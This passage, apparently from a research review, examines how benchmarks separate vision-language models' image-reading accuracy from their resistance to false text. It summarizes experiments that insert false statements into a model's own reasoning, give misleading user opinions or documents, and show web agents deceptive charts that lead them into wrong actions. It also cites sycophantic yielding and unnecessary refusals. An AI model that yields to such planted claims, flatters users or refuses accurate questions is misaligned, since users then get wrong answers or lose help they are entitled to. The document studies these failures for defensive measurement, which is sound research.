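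The researchers insert their false sentence at the start of the model's own thinking, as if the model had written it, rather than in a user's message or a document. In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly identifies a cap in a photograph as black. When its thinking opens with a false statement about the color, it answers "red", although it still has access to the photograph.

Before scoring resilience, Lyu and colleagues select a "capable set" for each model. An item qualifies if the model answers it correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one. They then sort the answers it gives after the false sentence:

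Recovery = correct answers / items in the capable set

Adoption = trap answers / items in the capable set

The rest are other errors or replies that ran out of space. The selection is meant to ensure that a wrong answer comes from failing to check the claim, not from being unable to see the answer. Recovery is therefore a stricter form of retention. In the 100-item example, it would be the 46 items the model gets right in all three versions divided by the number it gets right in both the clean and congruent versions.

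The table gives averages for the ten models, as percentages of their capable sets. The neutral sentence is only a statement that the model will examine the image carefully.

| Subject | Correct after neutral sentence | Recovery | Adoption | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 94.3 | 49.8 | 46.0 | 4.2 |
| Charts | 96.0 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 11.1 |
| Math | 93.6 | 77.6 | 14.3 | 8.1 |

When models failed on photographs, they nearly always adopted the false claim. On charts, more than a third of failures took another form, so trap avoidance would be 80.2%, compared with 69.1% for recovery. Recovery also varied widely between models. On photographs, Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84.0% of its items and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16.2%.

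Unclear pictures don't explain the failures, because average recovery was only 47.5% even on photographs where a model had originally given the right answer with a probability above 99%. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written description containing the same fact, average recovery rose from 50% to 86%. The models could often correct a false thought using written evidence, but had much more trouble checking it against a picture.

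The neutral sentence alone changes some answers. On math, GLM-4.1V-9B kept 78.9% of its correct answers after the neutral sentence and 75.7% after the false one. Its score after the false sentence was about 24 points below perfect, but only about 3 points below its score after the neutral one. Its 17.2% adoption rate shows that the false claim still influenced which wrong answers the model gave.

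The filter also makes models harder to compare, because each one is scored on a different set of items. The capable sets ranged from 555 to 979 items out of 1,000. Average recovery was 56.5% on the 544 photograph items that all ten models could solve, compared with 49.8% on their separate sets. A recovery rate should therefore come with the size of the capable set, and preferably with a second rate for the items that all models could solve.

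Resilience also depends on who appears to be making the claim. When Lyu and colleagues moved the same false sentence from the model's thinking to the user's prompt, Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery on a subset of the photographs rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%, reversing the two models' ranking.

### The stubbornness objection

A model can score well on resilience measures by ignoring all added text. Such a model has perfect retention, a swing of zero, and all-condition correctness equal to its clean fidelity. Its trap avoidance might fall slightly short of perfect, but only on items where it would have given the trap answer without the added text.

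Training can produce something close to this. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on conversations in which the user gave a misleading opinion and the reply always kept to the right answer. They then tested the model with right and wrong opinions on yes/no questions about images. Their "sycophancy rate" is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after a wrong opinion, or one minus retention. Their "correction rate" is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after a right opinion.

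| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Sycophancy rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.00% | 34.39% |
| Fine-tuned to resist wrong opinions | 0.55% | 6.18% |
| Trained to reflect first | 3.47% | 28.86% |
| Prompted to reflect, without training | 35.10% | 60.04% |

Plain fine-tuning raised retention from 87.00% to 99.45%, but the last column shows that the model had mostly learned to keep its first answer. Its score without any user opinion also fell, so its visual perception had not improved.

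The third version first describes the image in words, then considers whether the user is misleading or correcting it, and only then answers. It lost a little resistance but kept most of its ability to accept corrections. When Pi and colleagues left out the middle step, the correction rate dropped to 10.22%, which suggests that much of this ability came from weighing the user's claim. The last row shows that a high correction rate isn't enough either, because a model that agrees with everyone would fix all its wrong answers and lose all its right ones.

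*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in thirteen models that judged whether behavior in images was morally wrong. Models that corrected more of their errors after a user disagreed also introduced more new ones. But the user in that test gave no evidence, so a model could have switched to the right answer by chance. The paper calculates the error introduction rate as a share of initially right answers and the error correction rate as a share of initially wrong ones, as Pi and colleagues do. *PENDULUM* uses the same two names for its regressive and progressive sycophancy but divides by all questions. Janus-Pro's error introduction rate is 23% by the *PENDULUM* formula and about 48% by the other formula.

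Testers can answer the objection by including congruent text, especially on items the model gets wrong in the clean condition. The 100-item example has 20 such items, and a model that ignores text would correct none of them. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) varies only the text and keeps the image, question and answer options fixed. It tests accurate text alongside four unhelpful kinds, one of which describes a specific wrong option without naming it. Results were better with accurate text than with no text, so a model that ignored accurate text would miss that improvement.

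Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, make the same distinction for text-only chatbots. One of their rules requires a model to hold its position when the user merely insists, and another requires it to change it when the user supplies good evidence. They criticize an earlier test for counting every change of answer as sycophancy.

Separate scores can't entirely remove the conflict between the two aims. If a model can't see how many players are in a photograph, it has no visual basis for telling a true hint from a false one. If it accepts half of all hints on such items, it will benefit from half the true ones and be misled by half the false ones. To do better on both, it needs better vision or some other clue to which hints are reliable.

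A model can learn to check text against an image when the answer is visible. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B on examples that correct false claims using the image, and its overall recovery rose from 61.1% to 88.4%. It still answered more than 93% of items correctly when the inserted statement was true. Instructing models to check the image was less reliable because it also led some to doubt true statements.

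### When the text is the better source

A stubborn model should also fail when the image is poor and the text is good. Basavaraj and Chandel compare models with an "ideal observer", a standard from research on human perception in which each source counts according to the strength of its evidence. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of how much more probable one answer is than another. Here positive values favor the text's answer and negative values favor the image's. LO(I), LO(T) and LO(I, T) are the model's log-odds with the image alone, the text alone and both together. LO(∅) is its leaning with neither. If the two sources are independent, an ideal observer adds their evidence:

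LO(I, T) − LO(∅) = [LO(I) − LO(∅)] + [LO(T) − LO(∅)]

Suppose a clear image contributes −3 and a document contributes +2. The total is −1, so the model should go with the image. If blur weakens the image's contribution to −0.5, the total becomes +1.5 and the model should go with the document. Retention would count switching to the document's answer as a failure in both cases, but switching would be a mistake in weighing the evidence only when the image is clear.

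The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to the text relative to the image, where 1 is ideal. The ratio was 1.229 for LLaVA-1.6 and 1.322 for a much smaller LLaVA model, so both relied too heavily on the text. Qwen2-VL, at 0.937, was nearly balanced, and InternVL3, at 0.680, relied too heavily on the image. InternVL3 is the best of the four by the usual resilience measures. It abandoned 34.8% of its correct answers for a false claim, compared with 71.4% for the smaller LLaVA. Some of this loss came from removing a correct document that had helped the models give their original answers. By the ideal-observer standard, InternVL3 is resilient partly because it gives text too little weight.

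This standard measures a model only against its own reading of each source. If a model gives a false document high credence, the calculation counts that credence as evidence, so the standard can't replace a score based on the visual truth. But it does identify cases of unreasonable resistance. Basavaraj and Chandel also tried a safeguard that compares a model's answers with and without the document. It helped when documents were misleading, but going back to the image failed when the image was heavily degraded.

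A model's balance between the two sources can also change from one task to another. *Which Source Wins?* adds arithmetic problems to its conflicts between charts and reports. Each arithmetic item pairs a picture of one written problem with the text of another, and the model's answer reveals which problem it solved. The researchers then made either the picture or the text harder to read and measured how far the model shifted toward the source that stayed clear. For six open models they tracked this with a preference margin:

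m = (1/|a_T|) log p(a_T) − (1/|a_I|) log p(a_I)

Here a_T and a_I are the answers that the text and the image support, p is the probability the model assigns to each, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens. A positive margin means the model favors the text.

On arithmetic, five of the six models shifted more when the text deteriorated than when the picture did. On charts, all six shifted more when the picture deteriorated. The result held when the researchers adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy and replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model that they could judge only by its answers, showed the same reversal. When both sources were clear, it followed the text in 60% to 66% of the arithmetic answers that could be traced to one source. On charts, it followed the text only 3.5% of the time, even when the chart was slightly blurred.

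GPT-5.6-Luna could therefore look dependent on text in a test built only from arithmetic, but would look highly resilient in one built only from charts. The cause of the reversal is uncertain because the two tasks differ in several ways. The arithmetic sources pose different problems, while the chart and report address the same question, and the report states the needed figure outright. Blur also makes a source harder to read without making it less true, and the prompts required a single answer, so the models could not point out the contradiction or decline to choose.

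## The case for two scores

The case for reporting fidelity and resilience separately rests on three premises:

1. A model can fail a conflict item because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly and follows the text anyway.
2. Misreading and text-following need different remedies.
3. How well a model reads images doesn't predict how well it withstands false text.

If these premises hold, a developer can't tell from a single score what to fix, and nobody can infer how a model behaves with false text from how it behaves without it. *SIGNPOST-Bench* and *VisualTrust* both keep the two quantities separate. However, the evidence supports some pairs of scores better than others.

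### Misreading and text-following

Models do misread images. Basavaraj and Chandel's published figures imply that the four open models they tested answered only 68% to 75% of questions correctly from the image alone. It is harder to show that a model read the image correctly but still gave the trap answer. The answer alone isn't enough evidence, so several groups have examined models' internal activity.

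A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes words. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, converted the output of earlier layers into words as well, to see which answer each layer favored. For a picture of a red car with text calling it blue, they compared the probabilities of "red" and "blue" at each layer l:

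Preference at layer l = log [Pₗ(visual truth) / Pₗ(trap answer)]

A positive value means the model favors the image, and a negative one means it favors the text. On items where LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model, gave the trap answer, the average was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. So on average, the model leaned toward the image's answer ("red") before it gave the text's answer ("blue").

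The researchers also identified the layer at which each prediction changed most sharply. This change was toward the text in 85% of failures, and toward the image in 89% of the items that the model got right despite the false text. Some of this contrast is true by definition, because failures are the items on which the model ended up favoring the text. The earlier preference for the image is better evidence, although an average can hide failures in which the model never favored the image.

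To exclude misreading, Li, Cheng and colleagues kept only the items that a model answered correctly in five trials with text that agreed with the image. That left 1,212 of 5,969 items for LLaVA-1.5 and 5,252 for Qwen3-VL. The study therefore can't show how common misreading is compared with text-following. Some misread items may also have passed the filter, because the agreeing text supported the right answer and a model could have given it without reading the image.

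In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested models on images like the blue banana, which conflict only with the model's expectations. If misreading caused the wrong answers, a model's internal activity should contain a weaker trace of "blue" when it answers "yellow" than when it answers "blue". They showed ten open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, altered and ordinary versions of the same object and measured the distance between the resulting internal states. Across the models, the average distance for right answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance for wrong ones.

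The strength of this trace barely predicted whether an individual answer was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the stronger trace about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Linear probes could identify the color about equally well for right and wrong answers.

A probe can recover information that a model never uses, as Hua and colleagues conceded about their own probes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether models use such information by taking the internal states from a run on the yellow banana and inserting them, at one layer, into a run on the blue one. In nine models, this switched 60% to 84% of answers from the visible color to the expected one. Inserting only the states at the text positions switched 0% to 2%. The answers therefore depended on visual information held at the image positions.

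They also found that, across seven models, the rate of correct answers rose with the average lead of the visible color over the expected color in the final layer, with a rank correlation of 0.847. This is less informative than it looks, because the answer comes from the final layer. A model with a larger lead there would almost inevitably give the visible color more often.

#### False premises about film clips

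Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) returned to false text in *Senses Wide Shut*. For each of 500 film clips, their benchmark, IMAVB, has a standard and a misleading question about what is visible, and another such pair about what is audible. One visual question asks for the color of a woman's dress at the moment when a man faces someone in a maroon shirt. The misleading version calls the shirt blue. Both versions offer four colors, along with options saying that a visual or an audio detail in the question is wrong. The table shows results for the visual questions.

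| Model | Standard questions answered correctly | Misleading questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% |

OmniVinci usually answered as if the false detail were true. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught nearly all the false details but also rejected many accurate questions. Seven prompt variations did not solve the problem in the eight open models.

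Linear probes trained to detect a false visual detail from internal activity were 84.4% accurate for OmniVinci, even though the model rejected so few misleading questions. Two-thirds of the probe's examples were standard questions, so always guessing "standard" would score about 67%, and a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 73.4%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed whatever the words could predict and retrained the probes. Probes for seven of the eight open models still scored 76.7% to 80.7%. Those for the eighth scored nearly 100% from the second layer on, which Nguyen and colleagues considered uninformative.

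For false audio details, the same seven models scored 65.0% to 69.5%, below the 71.4% achievable from the words alone. The evidence that models detect a conflict without reporting it is therefore modest for vision and weak for sound.

#### One pathway for reading and deciding

*Believing Is Seeing* complicates the division between reading and deciding. It traces how evidence about an unexpected object in a picture reaches the answer in eleven open models. The picture again conflicts with expectations rather than with false text. The evidence moved from the image positions to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. The models used the same pathway when the image and the expectation agreed.

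There was no sign of a separate stage that first identifies what the image shows and then determines whether to use it. Misreading and text-following may be better understood as two ends of a range, with weak readings, which the text easily overrides, somewhere in the middle. The internal studies show that failures near the text-following end exist, but not how often they occur, and they mostly cover open models well behind the strongest of December 2026.

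### Different failures, different remedies

A model that misreads images needs better vision, perhaps through sharper input, a stronger image encoder or more visual training. A model that reads images correctly but follows the contradictory text needs to weigh its sources differently. If this is right, fixing one failure should do little for the other, or even make it worse.

Basavaraj and Chandel's safeguard returns to the image-only answer when the document changes a model's reply. When the document was false, the safeguard raised InternVL3's accuracy from 54% to 73%. When the document was correct and the image was heavily blurred, it lowered accuracy from 97% to about 44%. The other three models also gained accuracy in the first case and lost it in the second.

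Li, Cheng and colleagues designed a remedy for text-following alone. It looks for an answer that an intermediate layer favored and the final layer dropped, then partly restores it. The strength of the correction is

λ = D × (1 − ρ)

where D is the probability of the intermediate layer's top answer, and ρ is the proportion of that probability that survives to the final layer, capped at 1. If "red" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, then ρ is 0.25 and λ is 0.6. The corrected scores for the possible answers then take 60% of their weight from the intermediate layer and 40% from the final one. If "red" keeps its probability, λ is zero and nothing changes.

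This method adds no visual information and requires no training. On yes/no questions with false context, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 27.72% to 36.35% and Qwen3-VL's from 60.32% to 63.68%. LLaVA-1.5 still scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, and most of its errors remained.

The same method also improved results on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present and supplies no contradictory text. InstructBLIP's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, rose from 80.0 to 85.4. A method that makes models follow contradictory text less can therefore also reduce ordinary visual errors, perhaps because the model's learned associations override the image much as contradictory text does.

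Improving an image doesn't help much when it is already clear. In *Believing Is Seeing*, sharpening the unexpected object or increasing its contrast changed how often models followed the image by −4.5 to +0.8 percentage points. Cropping the image to the object lowered that rate in eight of nine models. Strengthening the internal components that carry evidence of the object worked better, but it made models follow the image in only 12% to 33% of the cases where they had overridden it.

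Some remedies raise one score but lower the other. Nguyen and colleagues used a probe's output to make models more likely to choose the options that reject a false detail. OmniVinci's rejection rate, averaged over visual and audio questions, rose from about 3% to 52%, but its accuracy on standard questions fell from about 73% to 54%. In tests with no user opinion, plain fine-tuning by Pi and colleagues similarly lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's benchmark score from 1,846.5 to 1,753.7.

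The remedies therefore overlap more than the premise implies. But they can also move the two scores in opposite directions, so a developer has to measure both to know whether a change has helped.

### Whether one score predicts the other

If models that read images well also resisted false text well, the second score would add little. The most direct test of this, *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), gave 140 tasks to thirteen models acting as web agents, which operate a browser for a user. Each task had two versions that were identical except for the chart, which was misleading in one of them. In one task, the agent had to submit a city's largest water source for review. The printed figures were 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, but the misleading chart showed groundwater as taller.

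The table shows six of the thirteen models. For retention, the misleading chart takes the place of the false text.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Retention | Solved in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 59.7% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 83.6% | 59.0% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 41.0% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 36.4% | 27.9% |
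| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 56.5% | 34.3% |

Across the thirteen models, the correlation between clean accuracy and retention was −0.07. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-SOL had the same clean accuracy, but their retention differed by 18 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the fewest clean tasks but kept a larger share of those it solved than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 did.

When an agent failed a task that it had solved with the clean chart, it usually took the specific wrong action that the misleading chart encouraged. This happened in 616 of 689 such failures. Of the rest, 25 were irrelevant actions and 48 were timeouts.

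Thirteen models are too few to establish that there is no relationship. A 95% confidence interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.60 to 0.50, so the data are consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction. Each retention figure also has a sampling error of roughly 5 points, and such noise pulls a correlation toward zero.

Outcomes on individual tasks also seem unstable. When Li, Han and colleagues gave one GPT-5.4 agent a checklist for verifying charts, it solved 20 misleading tasks it had previously failed and failed 17 it had previously solved. The checklist may have caused some of these changes, but a net gain of three tasks looks more like variation between runs than a real improvement.

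The more serious limitation is that the misleading evidence is visual. An agent that chooses groundwater because its bar is taller has misread the chart rather than deferred to text. The closest cases to a text conflict are the 34 tasks, out of 140, in which labels or callouts on the chart contain a claim that the plotted values don't support. The reported correlation combines these with distorted axes, selective data and other visual tricks, so it supports the premise only by analogy.

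*MVI-Bench* (2025), another test with misleading images, shows that the scores can also diverge within a single model. GPT-4o answered 85% of questions correctly on the ordinary versions of the benchmark's optical-illusion images and 58% on the ordinary versions of its images about materials. On the misleading versions, the model lost 36% of its accuracy for illusions and 26% for materials, so it was more easily misled on the images it normally read better.

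#### Paired questions with false premises

*CAER* tested six open models on paired text questions about the same images. One question in each pair had an accurate premise, and the other had a false premise that the model had to correct. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct with accurate premise | Correct on both questions | Retention |
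|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.30% | 47.25% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.50% | 46.45% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-OV1.5-8B | 69.95% | 18.15% | 25.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.70% | 15.15% | 21.7% |
| LLaVA-OV2-8B | 65.20% | 12.25% | 18.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 57.45% | 33.65% | 58.6% |

InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B were less than 3 points apart on accurate questions, but Qwen3-VL-8B retained about three times as many of its successes. Ministral-3-8B did worst on accurate questions but retained more than twice as many as InternVL3-8B. The correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.09, but six models are too few to establish whether the columns are related, and so are thirteen.

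InternVL3-8B's lost successes made up 54.55% of all images. In nearly all of these cases (52.25% of all images), the model accepted the false premise rather than becoming confused or evasive.

Ministral-3-8B may be resilient partly because it objects more readily. It unnecessarily refused 5.70% of the accurate questions, compared with 0.50% for InternVL3-8B and 1.25% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These refusals are too few to explain the difference in retention, but they are a reason to report refusal rates alongside it.

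#### The same images with and without a false document

Basavaraj and Chandel's results allow another comparison if image-only scores replace their clean scores. Their four models scored between 92.5% and 94.2% in the condition the paper calls clean, but that condition includes a correct document. Image-only scores measure clean fidelity better, and we can calculate them from the safeguard's results because the safeguard always ends up with the image-only answer.

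| Model | Image only | With a false document |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 75% | 32% |
| Qwen2-VL | 74% | 44% |
| InternVL3 | 73% | 54% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 68% | 24% |

The three larger models were almost equally accurate with the image alone, but their accuracy with a false document differed by up to 22 points, and the model with the highest image-only score had the lowest score of the three with a false document. A newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better with a correct document, answering 96.8% of a 500-item subset correctly. But when the document was false, it switched to the document's claim on 34.1% of the questions it had answered correctly, about the same as InternVL3's 34.8%.

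Tests of supplied text support this premise more consistently than the other two. They provide several clear counterexamples, enough to show that clean fidelity can't be used as a measure of resilience. We still don't know whether the two are weakly related across models in general.

### The algebraic objection

Even if fidelity and resilience are different things, two scores may fail to measure them separately. Every response to a conflict item is either correct, the trap answer or something else. Let F be the share of correct responses (conflict fidelity), T the share of trap answers, and R the share of everything else, including other errors, abstentions and unreadable replies. The three shares add up to 1, so

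Trap avoidance = 1 − T = F + R

On the same conflict items, trap avoidance therefore equals conflict fidelity plus R, the rate of responses that are neither correct nor the trap. It cannot be lower than conflict fidelity, and when R is small, the two scores will rise and fall together across models, whichever models are tested. With two answer options and no invalid replies, R is zero and the scores are identical. *Beyond What They Say* (2026), a study of misleading cues in images and text, reports, for example, that on its two-option questions the rate of errors that matched the cue equaled the rate of all errors among valid answers.

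When R isn't zero, trap avoidance does add information, but not necessarily about resilience. In the *CAER* results, InternVL3-8B corrected 22.40% of false premises and accepted 73.95%, for a trap avoidance of 26.05%. LLaVA-OV1.5-8B corrected only about 2 points more, 24.60%, but accepted just 57.75%, for a trap avoidance of 42.25%. R accounts for 14 of the 16 points between them, at 3.65% for InternVL3-8B and 17.65% for LLaVA-OV1.5-8B. Most of LLaVA-OV1.5-8B's R consisted of answers based on prior knowledge or unsupported guesses.

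The objection rules out pairing conflict fidelity with trap avoidance on two-option questions. On questions with more options, reporting the pair is equivalent to reporting F and R, but it would be clearer to report R directly, split into other errors and abstentions.

The objection doesn't apply when fidelity is measured in the clean condition. Even with two options, clean fidelity and trap avoidance are calculated from different sets of responses, so neither determines the other. Retention is even less open to the objection, because it can take any value from 0% to 100% whether a model's clean fidelity is 80% or 40%.

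Retention is tied to conflict fidelity, however. If C is clean fidelity, K is retention, and G is the share of initially wrong items that become right under the false text, then

F = C × K + (1 − C) × G

In the earlier example of 100 items, this gives 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.50. False text seldom leads a model to the right answer, so G is usually small and conflict fidelity (F) is close to C × K. F therefore adds little information for someone who already knows C and K.

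All-condition correctness does only partly better, because clean fidelity sets a ceiling on it.

### The causal objection

Two scores can also be arithmetically independent and still reflect one underlying ability. If models follow contradictory text mainly because their interpretation of the image or video is uncertain, resilience might be little more than another measure of vision.

Pi and colleagues tested this by lowering the resolution of their images. They counted a "flip" whenever adding a user's opinion changed a model's answer.

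| Model | Full resolution | One quarter | One sixteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.52% | 20.50% | 22.22% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 11.09% | 11.90% | 12.53% |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 18.64% | 21.02% | 22.30% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.97% | 12.24% | Not reported |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 10.75% | 10.87% | Not reported |

The flip rate rose every time the resolution fell, by at most 4 points in total. Flips also include helpful changes, such as a wrong answer that a user corrected, so the table doesn't measure yielding to false text alone. Without any user opinion, InternVL2-Llama3-76B had the same benchmark score at full resolution and at one sixteenth of it. If its higher flip rate isn't noise, the model became easier to sway before it began to make more mistakes. Pi and colleagues would expect this, because they think low confidence in images causes the yielding.

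Replacing the image with a text description had a larger effect. On questions about objects, numbers, positions and colors, a description that included the relevant fact lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's flip rate from 8.68% to 2.08% and GPT-4o's from 12.36% to 7.5%.

Blur can have a far larger effect than Pi and colleagues measured. In *Believing Is Seeing*, the strongest blur lowered the rate at which models followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the opposing expectation was weak or strong. The images there contradicted the models' own expectations, not supplied text, so the size of the effect may differ for supplied text. Three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also followed the image less as it became less clear.

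The size of this effect depends on how testers degrade the picture. Many models shrink an image before processing it, which removes most of the blur or noise added at full size. For three models with a fixed input size, *Believing Is Seeing* found almost no effect of clarity when the researchers degraded the full-size image, but a clear effect when they degraded it after resizing. Lowering the resolution could also have little effect if the reduced image still has about as much detail as the model can take in. That might explain why some of the changes in Pi and colleagues' experiment were so small.

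Basavaraj and Chandel's results suggest that false text does more harm when the image is poor. They gave models one correct document and up to 20 false ones that differed only in the answer. With only the correct document, the models scored at least 95% even when the image was heavily blurred, because they could take the answer from the text. With a clear image and 20 false documents, InternVL3 scored 48.7%. Blur and false documents together lowered InternVL3's score by 43 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the other models' scores by 17 to 33 points more. A model with a blurred image has little basis for choosing among contradictory documents.

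#### How far image quality explains yielding

These experiments show that the clarity of an image affects how much a given model yields to text. They don't imply that models with better vision yield less, and the comparisons of charts, false premises and documents include many pairs in which the model with better vision doesn't yield less. Both findings can hold because every model may become easier to mislead as its images get worse, while some models yield to text much more than others at any given level of clarity.

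Image clarity also doesn't explain most individual outcomes. In *Believing Is Seeing*, clarity and the strength of the model's expectation together accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation in whether models followed the image, measured on items not used to fit the formula. The models that Lyu and colleagues tested often yielded to the text even on photographs they had read with high confidence.

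The objection does weaken any resilience score that includes items the model can't read, such as trap avoidance over all items or all-condition correctness. A model with poor vision may give the trap answer because it has no better evidence, and its low score is then a weak measure of how it treats text when it can see. Both scores can help predict how often users will get wrong answers, but neither separates resilience from vision.

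Retention excludes the items that a model misreads in the clean condition. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* likewise starts from questions that the models answer correctly without misleading text. But a model can answer correctly with little confidence. One that chose "three players" with a probability of 51% counts as having read the photograph as well as one that chose it with 99%, although the first is much easier to sway. A model with many low-confidence correct answers will therefore have lower retention even if it gives text no more weight than other models do.

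Testers can remove most of this difference by grouping items by the probability a model assigns to the right answer in the clean condition, then comparing models' retention within each group. They can also report retention at each level of blur. The table summarizes the possible pairs.

| Pair of scores | Algebraic objection | Causal objection |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict fidelity and trap avoidance | Fails: identical with two options, and otherwise separated only by R | Fails: unreadable images can lower both |
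| Clean fidelity and trap avoidance | Survives | Fails: includes items the model can't read |
| Clean fidelity and all-condition correctness | Survives in part: the second can't exceed the first | Fails: includes items the model can't read |
| Clean fidelity and retention | Survives | Survives in part: excludes misread items but not uncertain readings |
| Clean fidelity and retention at matched confidence | Survives | Largely survives |

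The last pair is the hardest to calculate because it needs enough items at each level of confidence, and probabilities aren't always available for commercial models. Without them, Basavaraj and Chandel couldn't calculate any confidence-based measure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testers can instead ask each clean question several times and keep the items that a model always gets right. Li, Cheng and colleagues used a similar method with five trials, but they included agreeing text that could give the answer away.

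## How the two scores are combined

A leaderboard ranks models in a single order, so many benchmarks merge fidelity and resilience into one number. The merging method can change that order. The table shows the results of six methods for three imaginary models. The weighted versions give resilience 60% of the weight.

| Method | Fidelity 0.9, resilience 0.5 | Fidelity 0.5, resilience 0.9 | Both 0.7 |
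|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, (a + b)/2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Product, ab | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean, 0.4a + 0.6b | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean, a^0.4 × b^0.6 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic mean doesn't penalize imbalance, because a high score on one quantity fully offsets a low score on the other. The harmonic mean, the product and the minimum all rank the balanced model above the two uneven ones.

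The minimum penalizes imbalance more than the harmonic mean or the product does, even though the product gives the lowest numbers. To tie with the uneven models, a balanced model would need about 0.67 on both scores under the product, 0.64 under the harmonic mean, and 0.50 under the minimum. The product is lowest mainly because multiplying two fractions gives a smaller fraction.

The first four methods are symmetric, so they give the same result when the two scores are swapped. A reader who sees 0.64 can't tell whether the model misreads images or follows false text. The weighted methods score the two uneven models differently, but only because someone has decided in advance which weakness matters more.

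### Reasons for choosing a method

*PRISM-VLM* uses the harmonic mean to combine seven scores for compact models, including plain accuracy and resistance to a user's objections. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, kept its answer through all three objections on only 1.1% of the items it first answered correctly. The arithmetic mean of its seven scores is 0.375, but its published combined score is 0.065, the lowest of 42 models. Without the resistance score, the harmonic mean would be about 0.31.

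The combined score is deliberately severe because the benchmark's designers wanted to stop a strong score from hiding a weak one. This also makes it very sensitive to small changes near zero. If Gemma-3-4B had kept its answer on 2.2% of items instead of 1.1%, its combined score would have risen to about 0.11.

The designers also prefer the harmonic mean because it correlates less with plain accuracy. Across the 42 models, the correlation was 0.79 for the harmonic mean, 0.84 for the geometric mean, and 0.87 for the arithmetic mean. This is a weak reason on its own, because random numbers would correlate with accuracy even less.

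Fixed weights make the designers' priorities explicit. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on judging what is visible in an image, gives 70% of its final score to correct answers with well-judged abstention, 15% to robustness against small edits, and the remaining 15% to two smaller components. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 on the main component lowers the final score by 28 points, while the same fall on robustness lowers it by only 6. The stated reason for these weights is a "safety-first" priority, and a designer with other priorities could defend quite different ones.

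The methods can also be tested against an outside standard. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) scores models' explanations of their answers, including how well each explanation fits the image. It takes the average, the product and the minimum of two such scores and checks how well each indicates whether the model's answer is right. Conflict benchmarks could similarly check which combined score best predicts errors in real use.

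### The product that counts items

One combination has a direct meaning without any choice of weights. Clean fidelity multiplied by retention is the share of all items that a model answers correctly both with and without the false text. As before, cᵢ and fᵢ mark correct answers in the clean and conflict conditions:

Clean fidelity × retention = (Σ cᵢ / N) × (Σ cᵢfᵢ / Σ cᵢ) = Σ cᵢfᵢ / N

Multiplying the two scores cancels out the number of correct clean answers. In the earlier example of 100 items, the product is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The same calculation applies to the earlier table from Li, Han and colleagues, where clean accuracy multiplied by retention gives the share of tasks that a web agent solved in both versions.

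Conflict fidelity differs slightly from the product because it also counts items that the model answers correctly only when the false text is present. The example had 2 such items, so conflict fidelity was 50% and the product was 48%. Guessing can make the difference much larger. A model that picks at random between two options, independently each time, has a conflict fidelity of 50% but gets only 25% of items right in both conditions. Anyone who reports the product should therefore compare it with the score from random guessing, which is 25% on two-option questions and 4% on five-option ones.

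*When Audio and Video Mislead* (2026) tests whether models can recognize emotions in conversations, and it reports the two kinds of change separately. "Harm" is the share of correct answers that become wrong after the researchers add an input, and "Benefit" is the share of wrong answers that become right. The added input is the conversation's genuine audio or video, so a large Benefit would be a good result. If the added input were false text, a large Benefit would mostly suggest guessing or unstable answers.

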